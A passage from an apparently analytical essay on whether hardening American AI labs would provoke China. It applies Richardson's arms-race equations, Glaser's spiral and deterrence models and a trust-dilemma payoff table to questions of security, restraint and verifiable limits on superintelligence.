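This holds as long as kl is smaller than ab. If kl is larger, the two countries' reactions to each other outweigh the factors that slow their effort, and effort grows without limit.

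Now compare two imaginary pairs of rivals, one mostly self-driven and one mostly reactive, with a = b = 1 in both.

| | Self-driven pair | Reactive pair |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction, k = l | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Standing drive, g = h | 10 | 2.5 |
| Chinese effort, x* | 12/0.96 = 12.5 | 4.5/0.36 = 12.5 |
| Part of x* that is reaction | 2.5 | 10 |
| Rise in x* if h rises by 1 | 0.21 | 2.22 |

Spending is 12.5 in both pairs, so you can't tell them apart from spending alone. But if the US increases its effort slightly for its own reasons, Chinese effort rises about ten times as much in the reactive pair as in the other.

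That rise is k/(ab − kl), which doesn't contain g. If both countries have the large drive of 10 and the strong reaction of 0.8, Chinese effort settles at 50, and one more unit of American drive still raises it by 2.22. A strong or long-standing drive therefore isn't evidence that the reaction is small.

Nearly two thirds of the extra Chinese effort in the reactive pair comes from the United States responding to China's response, and from the further rounds that follow. If the United States ignored Chinese effort altogether (l = 0), that extra effort would be 0.8 rather than 2.22.

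Strong reactions also take longer to develop. After one unit of time, Chinese effort in the reactive pair has risen by 0.22, a tenth of its eventual rise. In the self-driven pair, the eventual rise is much smaller, but a quarter of it has happened by then. China did not retaliate in the weeks after the US security agencies' advisory of September 2026, which would be unsurprising in either pair.

All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured k for China.

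### Can past spending reveal the reaction?

Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the equations allow, and he counted this as support. Smith explains that the test is weak because spending would also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry were pushing it up, or if both countries were reacting to a third. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas went further and argued that arms races are driven from inside each country.

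Later researchers estimated the equations directly, and most surveys of their work find little evidence that rivals respond to each other's military spending in a stable way. India and Pakistan were a partial exception between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. This record offers only weak support for the independent-drive argument, because the estimates change with the measure of spending, the exchange rate and the number of years a researcher allows for a response.

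AI spending would be harder still to analyse. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to classify AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology. A Chinese hospital's AI budget, for example, would count towards x without threatening anyone. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises the view of the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who notes that military spending on AI is growing far more slowly than spending does in real arms races. He thinks the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. If he is right, the spiral account could still apply.

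Richardson himself was modest about his equations, which he said described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### Does hardening act like arms?

In the worked example, the Americans did more of whatever worried China. But a lab that encrypts its weights has not trained a bigger model, so y may not change, and if it doesn't, the equations predict no reaction. Better security might even lower l, if Americans who trusted it felt less need to respond to each Chinese advance.

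Hardening could also change k. If Chinese officials took the guards around a lab as proof that every American model was part of a weapons programme, they would react more strongly to the same American effort. Raising k from 0.2 to 0.3 in the self-driven pair lifts Chinese effort from 12.5 to about 13.8 with no increase in American drive. So even a mostly self-driven China could respond noticeably to hardening if it changed how Chinese officials saw everything else the Americans were doing.

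Whether a security measure does this probably depends on how it looks from outside as much as on how well it works.

### Ambitious and frightened at once

Jervis's spiral model assumes an adversary driven only by fear, and his deterrence model assumes one driven only by ambition. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) treats fear and ambition as separate qualities, so a state can have both. He calls a state "greedy" if it wants to expand for reasons other than its own security.

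| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Not greedy | Little reason to compete | Spiral model |
| Greedy | Deterrence model | The case both models overlook |

China's own reasons for wanting AI are like greed in Glaser's argument, because no American reassurance would remove them. But Glaser was writing about military expansion, and wanting to lead the world in AI is not greed in his sense. In Richardson's terms, an insecure greedy state has a large g and a large k.

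Glaser returned to such states in Foreign Affairs (2024), where he called them "mixed" and thought China and Russia were probably both examples. A rival has to deter a mixed state, but a stronger deterrent can frighten it, which makes it harder to deter. Restraint alone is risky too, because the state may take it for weakness.

His account of Ukraine shows how badly a compromise can turn out. If Russia was a mixed state before 2022, then raising the prospect of NATO membership for Ukraine while keeping it outside the alliance may have been worse than either alternative, because it may have alarmed Moscow without giving Ukraine the protection of membership. The equivalent for AI labs would be to announce that they are national-security sites before their security is any good. If protection against the best state hackers needs about five more years of research, the announcement could alarm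 Beijing while it is still able to steal the weights.

This matters even if Washington isn't sure that China is a mixed state. Glaser notes that a government unsure whether its rival is frightened or greedy may end up with much the same policy as one facing a rival that is both.

### Quiet locks and public designations

Quiet technical security means measures such as encrypting model weights, limiting who can copy them and requiring several people to approve code changes. A public designation means the government declares a lab or its models a national-security asset, perhaps with guards, clearances and an official programme. In 2024 the congressional commission on US–China relations recommended something similar, a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI.

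The quiet version can keep a lab's security measures out of public view, but it can't hide the lab itself. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that China would probably notice an American project nearing superintelligence from its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers' movements. This weakens the fear that a silent lab would leave Chinese analysts with only assumptions, because they would know roughly how large the project was, though not what its models could do.

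A designation would lend official weight to the labs' claims about AGI, which encryption would not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to race for superintelligence or pause. In the model, states are more willing to race when they are confident that someone can build it, and moderate doubt makes pausing rational in more situations. If that holds outside the model, an official American endorsement of those claims would be a mistake.

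Glaser's account of the Obama administration's "pivot to Asia" supports the same conclusion. Chinese officials thought the US forces already in the region were sufficient for their stated purposes, so they saw moving more forces there as hostile. They might likewise be suspicious of security that went well beyond what the risk of theft required. Ordinary security measures should arouse less suspicion, because Chinese intelligence agencies know better than anyone how much theft the Americans have to fear.

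Direct evidence that quiet measures provoke less is thin, though China's protest over the DeepSeek order did come only after Washington published it.

Some of the strongest measures can't be kept secret. The press would almost certainly find out if a government gave thousands of researchers security clearances or moved a data centre onto a military base. Such measures also have drawbacks at home. Katzke and Futerman warn that intense surveillance could deter talented people from joining, and that gathering a project in one place would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

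They also think successful security could be dangerous. China may keep pace if it can steal American research, but if it can't, and it believes that superintelligence would leave it at America's mercy, it may attack the American project instead. They write that the attack might be limited, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. The independent-drive argument leaves out this risk, as it does China's bans on mineral exports.

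Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about preventive war. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, but they think an attack more likely if the rival's leading AI were plainly improving itself very fast. So at present, the risk that better security would provoke an attack is probably small. That risk would grow as models became more powerful, but so would the harm from a theft.

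### Theft, secrecy and urgency

Even if China's goals stayed exactly as they are, its spies, labs and safety testers could behave differently.

Theft is the most direct example. Better security might persuade some thieves to give up, but the developers who copied American models in 2026 mostly looked for another route. State spies who could no longer hack a lab could turn to its employees. Katzke and Futerman list bribery, extortion and ideology among the weaknesses that technical measures can't remove. More recruitment of insiders would do real harm to the labs even though it wouldn't appear in any Chinese plan, and that harm would be harder to measure than blocked accounts.

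Chinese labs might also publish less, which would hurt American developers, who also learn from Chinese work. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, mention reports that after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Meta assembled engineers in "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques. So far there is little sign of a general move toward secrecy, since Chinese companies still release many of their best models.

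Urgency may matter most, because a developer can hurry without spending more. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, safety work slows progress. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and a state that pauses avoids that risk. A Chinese lab that skipped its safety tests to save two months would put everyone in more danger without changing its goal, its budget, or x in Richardson's equations.

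Hardening could raise or lower urgency. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when two states are almost level, so an American lead that theft couldn't erase might give American labs time to be careful. But China might take greater risks to catch up if it lost access to American methods. No evidence from 2026 shows which effect is stronger.

For these reasons, even if China's goals are fixed, it does not follow that hardening has little downside. That claim is most plausible for quiet technical security, which gives Beijing little to interpret, and much less plausible when Washington makes a public designation.

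### One-sided restraint and the trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival. On these assumptions, they argue, a race would risk both a war to stop the leader and the loss of control over a system stronger than any army. Even if the winner kept control, a few people at home might use the system to seize power. The United States and China should therefore both prefer that neither builds superintelligence, and each would race only because it expects the other to.

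They call this a trust dilemma. It has the same structure as the Stag Hunt, and they illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If p is the probability that China holds back, restraint pays for the United States when

10p > 2p + (1 − p),

which means when p is above one ninth. Katzke and Futerman give no such figure, but they argue on this basis that verification can be far from perfect.

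The threshold is so low because a state that holds back alone scores 0, only one point worse than in a mutual race. Yet Katzke and Futerman describe being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If that outcome scores −10, the United States needs p above 58%. If racing alone scores more than 10, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a mutual race is also close to the worst case, which would keep the gap small. Readers who think superintelligence is likely to stay under control have less reason to accept this reply.

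In a trust dilemma, even one-sided restraint leads a rival to hold back too, if the rival believes it. With the US holding back, China's payoff would be 10 if it did the same and only 2 if it raced alone. The H20 and H200 chip episode was not a fair test of this, because Washington was offering to sell chips rather than slow its own AI work.

The trust dilemma is only one of four situations Roussel and colleagues find in their model. The consequences for restraint below follow from their definitions of these situations.

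| Situation | If the leader alone holds back | If both agree to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony: catastrophe frightens both too much to race | The other holds back too | The agreement is hardly necessary |
| Trust: each holds back if it expects the other to | The other holds back if it believes the leader | The agreement lasts if both can check it |
| Subversion: the leader prefers to pause, the laggard to race | The laggard races to catch up | The laggard gains by cheating |
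| Preemption: both race | The other races | At least one side gains by cheating |

An advocate of the independent-drive argument would probably place China in the model's Subversion or Preemption situation, as a country that is behind and determined to lead. One-sided restraint would then achieve nothing, or give China the lead. But which situation applies depends on how much each government fears losing control of superintelligence, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is rising. Most of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, many of them American, which are weak evidence of what Xi Jinping thinks. Their paper is also a preprint that no journal has reviewed.

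### Limits that both sides can check

China might ignore American restraint and still accept a deal. In Richardson's equations, one-sided restraint means lowering h, and in the self-driven pair, cutting h by one unit lowers Chinese effort by only 0.21. An agreement instead limits x and y directly. Each side gives up something it still wants in exchange for the other doing the same.

The Soviet Union behaved in this way in the 1970s. Its military spending rose steadily while the Americans cut theirs, yet in 1972 it signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Glaser explains that the treaty essentially banned defences that could have threatened the other side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union accepted limits in return for American ones, an exchange that had not been part of any American budget cut. The treaty restricted one part of the competition but did not reduce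 the drive behind it. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, and Glaser thinks both would have been safer if they had banned such missiles too.

Missile defences are easier to count than AI models. Katzke and Futerman use Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that nobody is cheating, but not so much that they learn how to defeat the weapons. Hardening makes this problem worse, because inspectors allowed into a lab could steal from it.

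Katzke and Futerman think a limit on superintelligence could avoid most of the difficulty, although a limit on AI in general could not. Hospitals, companies and armies use ordinary AI, and inspectors would struggle to tell their uses apart. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Governments could also keep the computers that train the largest models away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors at one site would learn nothing about the other. The weights and training methods would stay secure throughout. A lab can therefore harden its security and still comply with a verified limit, provided that the inspectors are checking computing power.

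Such limits may not last. If developers learn to spread training across many sites, or to train with much less hardware, large data centres will stop being a reliable sign of AI training. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They consider joint research on AI safety a more modest aim that could succeed even if negotiated limits fail.

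The claim that restraint gains little is therefore sound for concessions that Washington makes alone and can reverse, but it does not apply to an exchange of limits. If China refused to limit its own AI work in return for restraint the US was already offering unconditionally, that would be poor evidence of what China would accept in a bargain.

### A rival that has not started racing

A defender of the spiral account can concede that China's drive is large and that its reactions so far have been small. In Richardson's equations, each unit of American effort produces the same reaction at every level, but real states may react strongly only past a threshold. Smith mentions work by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who argued that some newer military technologies bring increasing returns, so an arms race can settle at more than one level. A country could then stay at the low level through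 many small provocations and jump to the high level after one more.

China's government hasn't adopted AGI as a goal, but hardening American labs could change that. Mild Chinese responses to chip controls or blocked accounts would give no warning of such a change. Arbel and Tokson argue that race talk can bring about the race it describes. Donald Trump has already declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a military guard around an American lab might convince Chinese leaders that he meant it.

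The independent-drive reply is that a visible American success would convince them far sooner. The web essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* imagines the United States reaching AGI and showing it off, after which Xi Jinping declares a national emergency and China begins its own race. Leaving the lab poorly secured would not prevent this.

OpenAI's release of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 is a small precedent. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but the release showed that the approach succeeded. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that competitors redirected their efforts once they knew the goal was achievable. Given the short gap, DeepSeek may well have started before o1 came out, but o1 probably gave it more confidence.

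If a demonstration did set off a Chinese crash programme, its speed would depend partly on what Chinese spies could steal. Hardening would then be most valuable in the future that proponents of the spiral account fear. This is a good argument for technical locks, which protect the lab whether or not China is alarmed, but a weaker one for a public designation, which could alarm China years earlier. It also replaces the claim that hardening costs little with the claim that it is worth the cost, and a government that fully accepted the spiral account could agree with that.
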